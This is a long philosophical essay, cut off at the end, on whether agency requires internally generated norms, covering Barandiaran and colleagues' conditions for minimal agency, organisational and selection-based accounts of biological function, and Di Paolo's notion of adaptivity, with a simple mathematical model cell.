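# Normativity as a criterion of minimal agency

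## What the normativity condition says and the argument for it

Minimal agency is the least that a system must have to count as acting, and it does not presuppose beliefs, intentions or consciousness. Theoretical biologists, philosophers and researchers in artificial life (a field that builds and simulates lifelike systems) need this notion when they ask whether a bacterium or a simple robot acts, and how either differs from a stone rolling downhill. On one influential view, a system must meet the normativity condition to be an agent. It must regulate its interactions with its surroundings by norms that come from within, so that what it does can succeed or fail for the system itself.

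A medical case motivates the normativity condition. A person with Parkinson's disease has shaking hands. She is an individual distinct from her surroundings, and the shaking starts in her own body, yet the tremor is not something she does. So a thing can be a distinct individual and the source of a movement without acting when it moves. Agency therefore requires something more, and the dispute is over what that is.

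The argument goes back to *Defining Agency* (2009), an article by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde for researchers who model adaptive behaviour. Those researchers often spoke of agents, but their definitions used words that needed defining just as much. For instance, a standard AI textbook counted as an agent anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, which defines agency in terms of acting. *Defining Agency* starts by describing an agent, in terms meant to be uncontroversial, as a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a specific environment. It derives three conditions from this description.

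The individuality condition requires a system to mark itself off from its surroundings by its own activity. A pen, a lamp and a computer make up a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every individual depended on an observer for its boundary, that observer would need a second observer, and so on without end. Some individuals must therefore create their own boundaries, as a living cell literally does when it builds its membrane.

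Interactional asymmetry requires that the system, and not only the environment, change the conditions of their interaction. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, illustrates it with the difference between jumping and being pushed by the wind. Barandiaran and colleagues call any such change by the system a modulation. A system need not be modulating all the time to meet the condition. Energy use can't define the condition, because a gliding bird meets it while spending very little energy and letting the wind carry it. Statistical influence can't define it either, because a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it are physically almost alike for most of the way down. The diver differs because her own muscles changed the conditions under which gravity then took over.

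The tremor also involves modulation, which is why they add the normativity condition. A norm, in their sense, is a condition that a process must meet, and not meeting it counts as failure. At this minimal level, they use "norm" and "goal" interchangeably. When a system modulates an interaction to satisfy a norm, the modulation is regulation, and only regulation counts as action.

Their remark about planets shows that they use "failure" in a demanding sense. A planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. If one strays from its predicted path, astronomers have got a mass or a law wrong. Universal laws alone therefore never yield a norm. Some contingent fact about a particular system must make one outcome right for it and another a failure. An observer may find an animal's gait clumsy or efficient, but that standard belongs to the observer, and Barandiaran and colleagues want norms whose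 basis lies in the nature of the agent.

### The five test cases

Barandiaran and colleagues apply the three conditions to five physical and biological cases.

| Case | Is the system an individual? | Is it the active source of the interaction? | Does the norm come from the system? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits the cell | No |
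| Person with a Parkinsonian tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium steering by its metabolism | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The gas fails every condition. To begin with, its container determines where it begins and ends. In passive osmosis, water crosses a cell's membrane because the concentrations on the two sides differ. The cell maintains the membrane but does not drive or constrain the flow. Osmosis gets a conditional yes for normativity because the flow is good for the cell if it happens to balance the sugar concentration. The kitten's case is similar. Its body has to stay within a certain temperature range, but it is the mother who keeps it there with her warmth. Barandiaran and colleagues draw a parallel with a surgical patient, whose body benefits from an operation that the surgeon performs. Only the bacterium, which swims along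 chemical gradients under the influence of its own metabolism, meets every condition.

These verdicts concern interactions. The same kitten may well be an agent a minute later, when it crawls towards its mother.

Osmosis and the kitten show that normativity, even together with individuality, is not sufficient for agency. The tremor shows that the other two conditions are not sufficient without normativity. No case in the table has normativity without individuality, and Barandiaran and colleagues think there could not be one, since a norm must belong to someone or something. Their only argument that all three conditions together are sufficient is that they find it very hard to conceive of a system that meets them and is not an agent. That is thin support, and they present the whole definition as a proposal that models and experiments may force them to revise.

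The argument that the condition is necessary also has a gap. The tremor example shows that individuality and asymmetry leave something out, but it doesn't show that the missing element is a norm, and there are at least two other candidates.

### Intention, or control by the whole organism

Most philosophers of action would say that the Parkinsonian tremor lacks an intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* traces this standard conception to Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, who explained action through intentional action. In one version, an event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. If someone turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar is her action even if she didn't mean to do it, because she meant to turn on the light. Davidson added a causal theory, on which desires, beliefs and intentions must cause the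 movement in the right way. The tremor is not intentional under any description, so on this view it is not an action.

This account is hard to fault for humans, and it is arguably more natural than talk of norms, but it is difficult to extend to simpler organisms. Davidson held that a creature without language cannot have the relevant attitudes, and even philosophers willing to attribute such attitudes to some animals will hesitate to attribute beliefs to a bacterium. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that starting from human intentional action makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary forms of agency. Fermín Fulda argues that bacteria are neither mere machines nor fully cognitive, because their activities are too adaptive to be merely mechanical but lack the open-ended responsiveness to reasons that full cognition requires.

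One can accept both accounts by taking them to describe different kinds of agency. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the standard theory may describe one central kind, intentional agency, and leave room for more basic kinds. *Concepts of Agency* (Moss 2024) summarises how the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha orders the available concepts from least to most demanding. The least demanding counts anything whose motive force is internal as a source of action, while the most demanding requires an activity to express a prior mental intention. Concepts that involve some form of normativity lie in between. The tremor is an objection to the least demanding concept, since its motive force is internal, and a bacterium's swimming, if it is agency, is an objection to the most demanding one. Together the two cases make a fair argument for an intermediate concept.

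A rival account, however, covers the same cases. Burge (2009), in *Primitive agency and natural norms*, counts very simple organisms as agents, probably including amoebae and paramecia, and rejects the requirement for intentions as over-intellectual. Pollon's (2019) doctoral thesis, *Agency in the Natural World*, sets out the view in detail, working from the nearly identical wording of Burge's 2010 book. Burge starts from examples such as swimming, eating, mating and navigating, and finds in them "functioning, coordinated behavior by the whole organism" that comes from its central behavioural capacities and not purely from subsystems. Muscle spasms do not even count as behaviour of the individual, because they belong to a part of it, and the same presumably applies to the tremor.

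Burge's account includes functions but does not use them to distinguish actions from other processes. Shivering, coughing and sneezing all serve the organism, but Burge classes them as passive because they are peripheral processes that the central capacities do not normally coordinate. The two views therefore seem to disagree about shivering. Under the 2009 conditions, it looks like a successful action, because a distinct organism alters its own heat balance in line with a norm of its own body. Burge would not count it as an action.

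Pollon objects that Burge never explains what a central behavioural capacity is in a single-celled organism with no nervous system. Pollon argues that on the straightforward biological readings, all behaviour counts as action, and that a reading adjusted to fit Burge's examples depends on mental representation again. Burge might reply that he offered a rough characterisation guided by examples, not a definition. Pollon answers that such a flexible account could be made to fit any biological finding, which makes it trivial. The objection is strongest for single cells, the cases where minimal agency is at stake, and it gives some reason to prefer a criterion that names a kind of organisation to look for.

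This does not refute Burge's diagnosis of the tremor, though, and Barandiaran and colleagues come close to sharing it. When they introduce asymmetry, they remark that an agent drives itself as a whole rather than being driven by internal modules. Taken strictly, that remark implies that the tremor fails the asymmetry condition, so the normativity condition would not be needed to exclude it. The tremor meets the asymmetry condition only because their final formulation requires no more than a capacity to modulate. They also leave open how to treat reflexes, which are adaptive but run independently of the rest of the organism. How strongly the tremor supports the normativity condition therefore depends partly on how one defines asymmetry.

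### Two demands on a norm

The normativity condition has two requirements. First, the norm must arise from the system itself, not from an observer, a designer or a user. Second, the system must use the norm. Barandiaran and colleagues write that norms make sense only given conditions that "both enable and demand a system to distinguish between different physical outcomes" of its interaction with the environment. A system can meet the first requirement but not the second if some outcomes are good for it and others bad, but nothing in the system responds to the difference.

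Their table is mainly a test of where the norm comes from. Its heading is whether the system generates the norm, and the kitten gets a "yes" because its mother's warmth keeps its temperature within the limits of survival. The entry doesn't address whether the kitten registers being warm or cold. A real kitten no doubt does, but the verdict would be the same for one that did not. The osmosis example shows this more clearly, since a balanced sugar concentration can benefit a cell that has no means of detecting it.

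The tremor faces a stricter test than the kitten. It fails because its movements are not directed by, or responding to, any norm generated within the patient. Suppose the kitten's test applied instead, and that on a cold night the shaking produced enough heat to keep the patient's temperature in the safe range. The patient is an individual, the movement comes from her, and the outcome satisfies a norm of her body. The tremor would meet all three conditions and count as an action, even though it is still only a tremor. Feeling the warmth would not make it an action either, so long as the shaking went on regardless of what she felt.

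The idea of regulation excludes the lucky tremor, because it requires the movement to depend on the norm and not merely happen to satisfy it. That is surely what Barandiaran and colleagues intend, given how they introduce the term. Applying this requirement consistently would change two entries in the table, since passive osmosis and the warmed kitten would then fail on normativity as well as on asymmetry. Neither would become an agent, so the final column would stay the same. But regulation is already a kind of modulation, so any system that passed this stricter test would also pass on asymmetry, and normativity would come close to being the whole of agency instead of one of three conditions for it.

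Barandiaran's 2025 restatement keeps the three conditions and adds epileptic attacks to the example of the tremor. Barandiaran explains that both come from within but are not attributable to the individual as an agent. This repeats the verdict without choosing between the two tests. Other writers may share this imprecision. In *The Normative Turn in Enactive Theory*, Barrett traces the notions of value and normativity through enactive theory, the school of thought about mind and life in which Di Paolo is a leading figure, and finds a problematic ambiguity in how its writers define them.

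### Self-maintenance and the full definition

Barandiaran and colleagues address the demand about origin by proposing that norms arise in systems with a self-maintaining organisation, a network of processes that depend on one another and together keep the network in existence. In a cell, the standard example, reactions produce the membrane, and the membrane holds the reactions together. Such a system is precarious, meaning that it decays unless its own activity continues. Because a cell, unlike a rock, must keep working to persist, they argue, there is something it ought to do for its own sake.

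Their full definition builds this in. A system is an agent with respect to a particular interaction with its environment if and only if it meets two requirements:

1. It is a self-maintaining system open to its environment. Each process in it depends on at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other, and any of them would tend to run down in isolation. The system as a whole also depends on conditions that its own organisation specifies and that the environment affects.
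2. It modulates the interaction adaptively. The change in the terms of the interaction depends on the system, and it contributes to maintaining some of the processes that make the system up.

Nothing here mentions metabolism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless describes minimal agency as requiring metabolic self-maintenance, and infers that artificial systems cannot be minimal agents. Barandiaran and colleagues reject that restriction. They write that life is sufficient but not necessary for agency, and that the interdependent processes could be patterns of brain activity or social habits. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, likewise notes that the three conditions do not mention being alive.

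The second requirement should include the demand about use, but it is weaker than the discussion of norms suggests. A change is adaptive if it contributes to maintaining the system. The definition does not require the system to tell contributing changes from harmful ones, so the tremor that happens to warm the patient also satisfies its wording. Barandiaran and colleagues see at least part of this problem. They leave for later work the question of how a system can be "sensitive" or "responsive" to its own norms when those norms emerge from the organization of the whole system.

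## How a self-maintaining system comes to have norms of its own

Barandiaran and colleagues hold that a cell, unlike a rock, ought to do certain things for its own sake. The reasoning behind this has five steps:

1. A system far from thermodynamic equilibrium, such as a cell, decays unless matter and energy keep flowing through it and its own processes continue.
2. In a self-maintaining system, those processes depend on one another and on conditions outside the system.
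3. Some events therefore help the system to last, and others bring its end closer.
4. Whether the system goes on existing turns on which of these events occur.
5. So the system's organisation fixes what its processes ought to do, namely what keeps the system in existence.

Steps 1 to 4 describe physics and chemistry. A biologist could check them by blocking one process in a cell and watching what happens to the rest. The argument depends most on step 5, which introduces the word "ought". Someone could accept the first four steps and reject the fifth, holding only that some cells last and others don't.

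### The idea from Kant to Jonas

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant described organisms as self-organising wholes whose parts are means and ends for one another. *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) traces the modern account back to him through the physiologists who later studied how bodies keep their internal conditions steady. Kant was more cautious than his successors. He thought we have to judge organisms as if they had purposes, but did not claim to know that nature contains such purposes.

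Georges Canguilhem, a French physician and philosopher, objected to defining disease as a departure from the population average. A very slow resting pulse may be rare and still suit the person who has it, so the standard of health has to come from the individual organism. Canguilhem called life a "normative activity", meaning that organisms establish norms as well as follow them. Norm-establishing processes fix what counts as good or bad for a system, while norm-following behaviour has effects in the direction those norms require. A system can establish a norm without following it through its own behaviour, as when a kitten needs warmth and its mother provides it. Saborido and Moreno take up Canguilhem's view in their work on health and disease, treating malfunction as both a biological fact about an organism and an evaluation of it.

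Hans Jonas, a philosopher of biology, tried to explain how organisms could establish norms. An organism's metabolism constantly replaces the material in its body, so only its organisation persists, and only while the replacement continues. An organism therefore has to act to remain what it is, and Jonas concluded that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal". This is the strongest form of step 5, but Jonas's observation about metabolism supports only the steps before it, because something can need constant activity to continue without having continuation as a goal.

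### How organisation could fix a norm

Christensen and Bickhard (2002), in *The Process Dynamics of Normative Function*, make the argument more exact. They call a system autonomous if it holds together as a causal whole and does physical work to create the conditions for holding together. A rock holds together, but the cooling that formed it ended long ago, and it does no work to repair itself when damaged. Splitting a rock produces two smaller rocks, whereas a cell split at an arbitrary point usually dies because the work that held it together stops.

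Suppose that an autonomous system consists of three processes, A, B and C. A can run only while B and C each stay within a certain range of values. B and C depend on the other processes in the same way, and all three need certain environmental conditions to stay within ranges of their own. The whole organisation survives only within these limits, which Christensen and Bickhard identify with norms. A norm is then a relation between what a part does and what the whole requires, so nobody has to add it from outside.

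The heart and the rest of the body depend on each other. Circulation brings nutrients to cells and removes their waste, and the heart is made of cells that need both. For Christensen and Bickhard, the basic failure when a heart stops is that the body's need for fluid transport goes unmet. Whether the heart has failed to do its own job is secondary. They can also compare failures by which other processes depend on the one that failed. Every process in the body depends on circulation, whereas mild short-sightedness directly affects only the coordination of sight and movement, and an animal may compensate by listening more closely for predators.

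Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, start from the same idea but want to say what particular parts are for. Their central term is closure, a causal circle in which a system's activity helps to maintain the conditions that make the activity possible. They argue that closure grounds norms, since the system must behave in a certain way or cease to exist. A trait has a function, on their definition, if and only if it meets three conditions:

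- The trait contributes to maintaining the organisation of the system.
- That organisation helps to produce and maintain the trait.
- The system is differentiated, meaning that it produces distinct structures that contribute to its maintenance in different ways.

The heart meets all three conditions. Oxygen and food contribute to an organism's maintenance, but the organism does not produce them, so Mossio and colleagues call them useful but not functional. The organism's norms still apply to them, because it can have too little oxygen, for example.

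A body part can have a function even if a person can survive without it. People who lose their sight survive, but they have to find other ways of moving around and getting food. Mossio and colleagues call each such way of staying in existence a regime of self-maintenance. Every regime open to a person requires circulation. The eyes have a function because one regime depends on them, even though a person can switch to another that doesn't.

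### The candle flame

A candle flame seems to satisfy steps 1 to 4 without being alive. Its heat keeps the temperature above the threshold for combustion and turns wax into vapour. The air currents it creates bring in oxygen and carry away waste gases. If any of this stops, the flame goes out. So if step 5 is valid, the processes in a flame ought to do certain things.

Mossio and colleagues accept that flames have closure, which by their own argument is enough for norms. They deny only that the parts of a flame have functions, because all its chemical components converge on a single pattern and their contributions cannot be distinguished. To show where functions begin, they imagine a molecule that only catalyses the production of its own copies. Such a molecule has no function. If some of the molecules start producing a membrane that keeps raw materials concentrated, the catalysts and the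 membrane contribute in different ways, and both acquire functions.

The flame may not fall below this threshold. Mossio and colleagues credit it with heating, vaporising wax and drawing in air, and the air rises in a different place from where the wax melts. Whether these are several contributions or one seems to depend on how finely one describes the flame.

Christensen and Bickhard distinguish cells from simpler self-sustaining processes by their machinery. The howl of a public address system keeps itself going, but it relies almost entirely on the amplifier, whereas a cell has its own means of converting energy and responding flexibly to disturbances. In *A Process Model of the Emergence of Representation*, Bickhard calls a flame "self-maintenant" but, like Mossio and colleagues, thinks its parts are too simple to serve functions. He calls a bacterium "recursively self-maintenant" because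 it can also change how it maintains itself. It keeps swimming if the sugar around it is increasing and tumbles if the sugar is decreasing. A flame cannot make a comparable change, such as moving to a new candle when the old one runs low.

Some theorists would require more before speaking of purposes. In *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality*, Deacon and García-Valdecasas start from the observation that self-organising processes tend to undermine themselves. The better a flame burns, the sooner it uses up its wax. They propose linking such processes so that each supplies the other's boundary conditions and restrains the other's tendency to run down, a requirement that a lone flame would not meet.

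Defenders of the five steps would probably be more consistent if they accepted that the flame has norms. This would not undermine the account of agency, because a flame does not regulate anything in light of its norms. It draws in air in the same way whether or not the wax is about to run out. But accepting this would mean that a system can have norms of this kind without being alive, let alone having a point of view.

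### Design and natural selection as rival sources

Norms can also come from design. A coffee machine is broken relative to what its designers and users want from it, and the same machine could be broken for one purpose and work perfectly for another. Barandiaran and Egbert call such norms derived. Not all norms can come from design, because the designers' own goals also need explaining.

Natural selection is a more serious rival because it needs no designer. On the view developed mainly by the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a trait's function is the effect for which selection favoured earlier instances of it. Hearts are for pumping, not for making noise, because ancestral hearts spread by pumping. The view excludes flames, which have no history of selection. It also handles malfunction well, because a heart that can't pump descends from hearts that could, so pumping is still its function.

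| Case | Norms from selection | Norms from design | Norms from present organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new mutation helps its first bearer | The trait has no function yet | None | The trait already serves its bearer |
| An inherited trait now harms its bearer | The trait keeps its function, unless only recent selection counts | None | The trait may once have had a function but now works against its bearer |
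| An exact duplicate of an organism has no ancestors | Its organs have no functions | None, unless someone made it for a purpose | It has the same norms as the original |

Christensen and Bickhard use the new mutation to argue that the selection view is inconsistent. They say that selection can favour a mutation only if it is already useful, and that calling something useful means calling it good in some way. So selection presupposes norms and cannot be their original source. A follower of Millikan has a good answer, which is that selection requires only that the mutation's bearers leave more descendants. That is a plain fact, and norms enter later with the history. But if helping an organism to reproduce is a plain fact, so is helping it to survive. The answer that defends the selection view therefore also gives a reason to doubt step 5.

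Calf muscles are a less exotic example of usefulness without clear selection. They help blood to circulate when the legs move, which is partly why passengers who sit still for hours on long flights can develop blood clots. It is hard to establish whether selection shaped these muscles for pumping blood, but Christensen and Bickhard think one can say that circulation depends on them without settling that question.

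Suppose an animal's ancestors survived famines because they stored fat easily, but their descendants always have plenty of food and the fat makes them ill. On the selection view, the fat-storing mechanism is still performing its function, whereas Mossio and colleagues would say it has lost that function. Peter Godfrey-Smith narrows this difference by counting only recent selection, but even on his version, harm to the present animal does not determine whether the trait has a function.

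Millikan accepts that the duplicate in the table, a molecule-for-molecule copy that came about by accident, has no functions, because it has the wrong history. Bickhard makes the same point with an animal built in a laboratory, but he objects to defining function by history. He argues that the past can affect the present only through the present state of things, so a function that consists in having a history makes no causal difference.

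The objection shows that history is the wrong source for the norms that agency requires. The duplicate would starve without food just as the original would, and its swimming or foraging could succeed or fail for it in the same way. Historical functions could still be real. Being a scar also depends on the past, since an identical mark that was never a wound is not a scar.

### Whether the organisational account is historical too

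Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argue that the organisational account is a kind of historical account. They start from traits that benefit the next generation. Reproductive organs, for example, seem to have functions, but they do not keep the animal that has them alive. Mossio and colleagues admit this. They suggest that an organism and its descendants belong to a larger self-maintaining system, which reproductive traits help to maintain, but they concede that a theory of such systems has yet to be worked out. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) defend a solution of this type in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*. Artiga and Martínez reply that any plausible solution explains a trait's presence by what earlier instances of the trait did, as the historical account does.

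One can make the charge even within a single life. A heart's earlier beating, not its current beating, explains why the heart exists now, because the earlier beating kept alive the body that kept the heart alive.

The best reply is that this sort of history, unlike a history of selection, requires no ancestors, competing variants or differences in reproduction, only a causal circle that has gone round at least once. On Millikan's view, the duplicate organism's heart would have no function until selection had acted on its descendants. On an organisational view that includes some history, it would have one after the first few beats. This reply is probably enough for minimal agency, because the objection is strongest for reproductive traits, whereas the norms in question concern an individual's own survival.

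Malfunction strengthens the charge. A heart that has stopped pumping no longer contributes to the organism, so by the definition above it should have no function to fail at. Mossio and colleagues avoid this by assigning functions to types of trait within a class of systems, and comparing the failed heart with what hearts do in that class. Something then has to determine the class, and common descent is an obvious candidate. Christensen and Bickhard need no such comparison, because they take the failure to be an unmet requirement of the individual's other processes. However, this leaves open what it is for a part to *have* a function, and they expect selection to be part of the answer.

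### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume pointed out that statements about what is the case do not entail a statement about what ought to be. Step 5 seems to infer an "ought" from facts alone. A cell dies if it cannot move certain substances across its membrane, but it is hard to see which further fact would make moving them a requirement.

Barandiaran and Egbert take their answer from Kant, who looked for the norms of knowledge and morality in the conditions that make knowledge and moral action possible. In their example, if everybody lied all the time, communication in language would be impossible, so truthfulness is a norm of communication and not just a common habit. In the same way, a cell's norms come from what makes the cell possible, and nobody has to infer them from isolated facts about the cell. Barandiaran and Moreno (2008) say in *Adaptivity* that a system's processes must occur as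 they do for the system to exist.

But this "must" is conditional. A membrane must transport certain substances if there is to be a cell, just as snow must be loose if there is to be an avalanche, and nobody thinks that snow ought to be loose. Defenders have a reasonable account of how the cell differs. The cell keeps rebuilding its transport proteins and can do so only because they keep it alive, so their contribution to its survival helps to explain why they are there. Loose snow leads to avalanches, but that doesn't explain why the snow is loose. Mossio and colleagues note that this kind of loop in the cell fits Larry Wright's definition from the 1970s, according to which X has the function Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z results from X's being there.

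The loop makes survival a non-arbitrary standard for judging the transport proteins. It doesn't show that survival is good in any wider sense, or that anyone has a reason to promote it. Bickhard observes that a part of a parasite can be functional for the parasite and dysfunctional for its host, and the account gives no reason to side with either. Hume's worry was about moral obligation, which the argument doesn't address. The normativity condition requires only a standard of success and failure that comes from the system itself, and the loop provides one. Those who want a stronger "ought" would have to add, as a premise, Jonas's claim that existence is the organism's goal.

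Bickhard thinks he can show that the argument for Hume's gap is invalid. The argument relies on the assumption that a new term such as "ought" can enter a conclusion only as an abbreviation of terms already in the premises, as "bachelor" abbreviates "unmarried male". But a term can also be defined implicitly, by a set of statements, as whatever satisfies them all. The mathematician David Hilbert proposed to define the terms of geometry this way. Bickhard suggests that a living process similarly defines its favourable environments as those in which it can run to completion. Evert Beth's theorem that implicit and explicit definition are equally powerful seems to count against this approach, but Bickhard answers that the theorem fails for many kinds of logic and for finite models.

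Even if Bickhard is right about the logic, the conclusion is too weak. A lock implicitly defines the class of keys that would open it, but the lock is no better off for being opened. Bickhard needs to explain why the environments that a process picks out are *good* for it, and for that he has to go back to self-maintenance.

### How much the observer contributes

Another objection is that the norms come from whoever is describing the system. The biologist Humberto Maturana developed the theory of autopoiesis with Francisco Varela. The theory is a direct ancestor of the organisational account because it describes living things as networks that produce their own components. Yet Maturana held that purpose and function belong to an observer's description and play no part in how an organism works. In the philosophy of mind, Daniel Dennett held a related view. He said we adopt an "intentional stance"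 towards something when treating it as having goals predicts its behaviour well, and that there is no deeper fact about whether the goals are really its own.

Barandiaran and Moreno grant that modelling involves choices, since a scientist decides what to measure, assigns variables to it and looks for equations that predict how they change. Nothing in those equations implies that the system *must* work that way. But in a self-maintaining system, they argue, the dependence between processes is causal, and the network will cease to exist if a necessary process fails, whether or not anyone is watching. They also think that Maturana and Varela defined living systems too abstractly, by a pattern of closure that leaves out matter and energy, so that the environment appears only as a source of disturbances. If the flow of energy is part of what defines the system, the system needs its environment,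 or in their phrase is thermodynamically "hungry". A theory that leaves out this need for energy makes it easier to regard purposes as projections.

The objection would return if the notion of a self-maintaining system already contained a value judgement. Earlier accounts had this problem because they explained goals by feedback mechanisms and then explained the mechanisms as regulating for a goal. Christensen and Bickhard reply that their two conditions, cohesion and work, can each occur alone. A rock is cohesive without working to stay so, and many processes do work that contributes nothing to their own cohesion. One can therefore identify an autonomous system without first deciding what is good for it.

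This seems right about the basic dependence, but less so about detailed lists of functions. Mossio and colleagues say that what counts as a basic regime of self-maintenance depends on the context and on how one defines the class of systems. On their account, the nose has the primary function of warming and moistening air and may have a secondary function of supporting spectacles. Even the sound of the heart could acquire a function, because doctors use it in diagnosis and so help to keep the heart working. An observer has some freedom in listing such functions, but whether a cell survives without its membrane does not depend on the observer.

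### Pattern formation and internally guided self-maintenance

In the preprint *Agency at the Interface* (December 2025), Horibe and Suzuki try to separate a system's own dynamics from an observer's model of it. They distinguish structural self-organisation, in which patterns emerge under external constraints, from teleological self-organisation, in which the system generates the constraints itself and uses them to keep itself going.

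The teleological kind requires a loop between a system's microscopic state and its large-scale variables. Let X_t be the microscopic state at time t, such as the state of all the system's molecules. The system compresses X_t into a few large-scale variables of its own, V^S_t, which constrain what the molecules do. In a swimming bacterium, for example, the level of a signalling molecule called CheY-P sums up many chemical events and controls the flagella, the filaments that propel the cell. Horibe and Suzuki stress that the large-scale variables only restrict what the small-scale parts can do and involve no new physical force.

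They then define two gaps. The internal gap is the difference between the state that the system's own dynamics, F_S, anticipates and the state that occurs. In an agent, this difference prompts a correction. For example, bacteria usually swim toward sugars and amino acids, but they swim away when the concentration is high enough to upset the cell's internal balance. The external gap is the difference between F_S and F_O, an observer's model of the system as if it were pursuing some objective.

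A rolling stone has no large-scale variables of its own. In a Watt governor, which regulates the speed of a steam engine, the angle of the spinning arms constrains the valve, but the governor compresses no information. A bacterium has the complete loop, and Horibe and Suzuki count it as a minimal agent. They classify current AI systems as structural, because designers set the systems' objectives.

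The external gap cannot be what distinguishes agents, though. Horibe and Suzuki cite work showing that the biochemical network *E. coli* uses to navigate is mathematically equivalent to an optimal observer's model. This equivalence closes the gap, but the bacterium is still an agent. They respond that agency depends on how the dynamics arose and whether the system reorganises them when its circumstances change.

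The evidence offered for such reorganisation comes largely from evolution. *E. coli* suppresses its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because warmth has usually preceded a loss of oxygen. When experimenters reversed this correlation, the bacteria evolved a weaker association. Fruit flies kept in darkness for 1,400 generations acquired mutations that disabled genes for their light receptors. These are changes in lineages, so Millikan could equally cite them as support for norms from selection. The bacterium that turns away from too much sugar changes course within its own lifetime, but it inherited that response. Showing that an individual generates its own constraints would require a case in which a single organism reorganises its dynamics because its survival is at risk.

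## How survival limits become degrees of success and failure

Biologists and doctors describe organisms as failing at things while still alive. A bacterium can swim away from food and then turn back, and a heart can pump too weakly for years before it stops. If staying alive were the only norm that self-maintenance supplied, neither would count as a failure, because a system could fail only by dying. For norms to cover such cases, a system must be able to break them and survive, and some failures must be worse than others.

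Barandiaran and Egbert call this the problem of boundaries. If crossing a limit means death, the norm is all or nothing, but if a system can cross the limit and come back, a theory of norms has to explain how much leeway the system has and what determines the amount.

### Ashby's limits

The usual way of picturing survival limits comes from W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. In the 1950s, building on the work of the physiologists Claude Bernard and Walter Cannon, Ashby used the term "essential variables" for the internal variables on which an organism's survival depends, such as temperature or water content. If each essential variable has its own axis, the organism's condition at any moment is a point in a space, and the conditions under which it stays alive form a region of that space. Behaviour is adaptive if it keeps the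 point inside the region.

Animal behaviour researchers have modelled eating and drinking in this way, and engineers have designed robot controllers around similar limits. A robot's limits come from its designer, but an organism's limits can depend on its own chemistry. Barandiaran and Egbert imagine a cell whose reactions speed up so much above 57°C that it can't expel waste fast enough and bursts. With different reactions, the cell would have a different limit.

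Most models leave out this dependence. The modeller sets the limits and then studies how behaviour keeps the system within them. Randall Beer, who models simulated agents, conceded that separating an animal's behaviour from its survival limits is "fundamentally somewhat artificial", but thought it acceptable to take the animal's existence for granted when studying how it behaves. That seems right for Beer's purpose, but it doesn't help explain where norms come from, because the modeller has supplied them.

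Other models derive the limits from a simulated metabolism, but many of these include no behaviour. Barandiaran and Egbert had worked on models with both metabolism and behaviour, in which the limits were crude physical events, such as a cell running out of catalysts or bursting its membrane. But an organism usually loses the ability to sustain itself well before it falls apart. For example, a starving animal may be beyond recovery while its heart is still beating.

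Distance from the edge of Ashby's region varies by degree, but distance alone is a poor measure of how an organism is doing because it leaves out whether the organism is moving towards the edge. Two patients with a temperature of 40°C are equally far from the lethal limit, but if one's fever is still climbing and the other's has broken, only the first is getting closer to it.

### Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity

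The theory of autopoiesis has the same difficulty. A network either produces its own components or it doesn't. A cell that produces itself sluggishly is still producing itself, so the theory has no way to say that the cell is doing badly. Di Paolo (2005), in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*, therefore adds a second property, adaptivity. The definition is dense, and each of its clauses matters:

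- Adaptivity is a capacity to regulate the system's own states and its relation to the environment. A cell that switches to another nutrient and a cell that swims elsewhere can both show it.
- The system has this capacity only "in some circumstances". An adaptive organism may still meet a danger that it can't handle.
- The capacity matters when the system's states are "sufficiently close to the boundary of viability". Far from the boundary, nothing needs correcting.
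- Near the boundary, "tendencies are distinguished and acted upon" according to whether they lead towards it or away from it. This clause separates the two fevers.
- The system then changes a dangerous tendency into a safe one, or at least brings it closer to being safe. Slowing a decline can therefore count as a partial success.
- As a result, future states do not reach the boundary "with an outward velocity". The system may come right up to its limit, provided that it is no longer heading out.

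The definition replaces a rule about where a system may be with one about where it is going, which Barandiaran and Egbert regard as its crucial contribution. They also think the definition is too vague to measure. It does not specify how close to the boundary is "sufficiently close", or how to calculate a tendency. It also leaves unclear whether there might be several kinds of boundary, and whether a system could cross one of them repeatedly and survive.

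### A cell made of one equation

Barandiaran and Egbert answer these questions for a very simple model cell. In this model, A is the concentration of all the catalysts that make up the cell's self-producing chemistry, and F is the concentration of its food. Two units of A can turn one unit of F into a third unit of A, and the reaction can also run backwards. Meanwhile, A decays into waste that has no further effect. With the constants that Barandiaran and Egbert chose, A changes at the rate

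dA/dt = −(0.45/6)A³ + (1/2)FA² − A

The last term is decay, which is proportional to the amount of A. The middle term is production, which depends on the square of A because the catalysts work in pairs, so doubling A makes production four times as fast. The first term is the backward reaction, which uses three units of A at a time, so it grows with the cube of A and eventually stops the cell from growing.

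When F stays at 1.4, the cell has two stable states: A = 0, which is death, and A = 7.57. A tipping point lies between them, at about 1.76. A cell above the tipping point makes new catalysts faster than they disappear, until it settles at 7.57. A cell below it has too few catalysts to replace what it loses, so A falls towards zero even though the food supply is the same.

If food becomes scarcer, the upper stable state and the tipping point move closer together. Setting dA/dt to zero and dividing by A gives a quadratic equation that has solutions only if F is at least 2√0.3, or about 1.095. At that value of F, the two states merge at A = 3.65. If F is any lower, only death is stable, and a cell with a large stock of A just takes longer to die.

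The table below gives examples calculated from the equation, not taken from the article. With A = 5 and F = 1.4, the cell produces A at a rate of 17.5 and loses 9.375 to the backward reaction and 5 to decay, so it grows at 3.125. If F is 1.0, production falls to 12.5 and the cell shrinks at 1.875.

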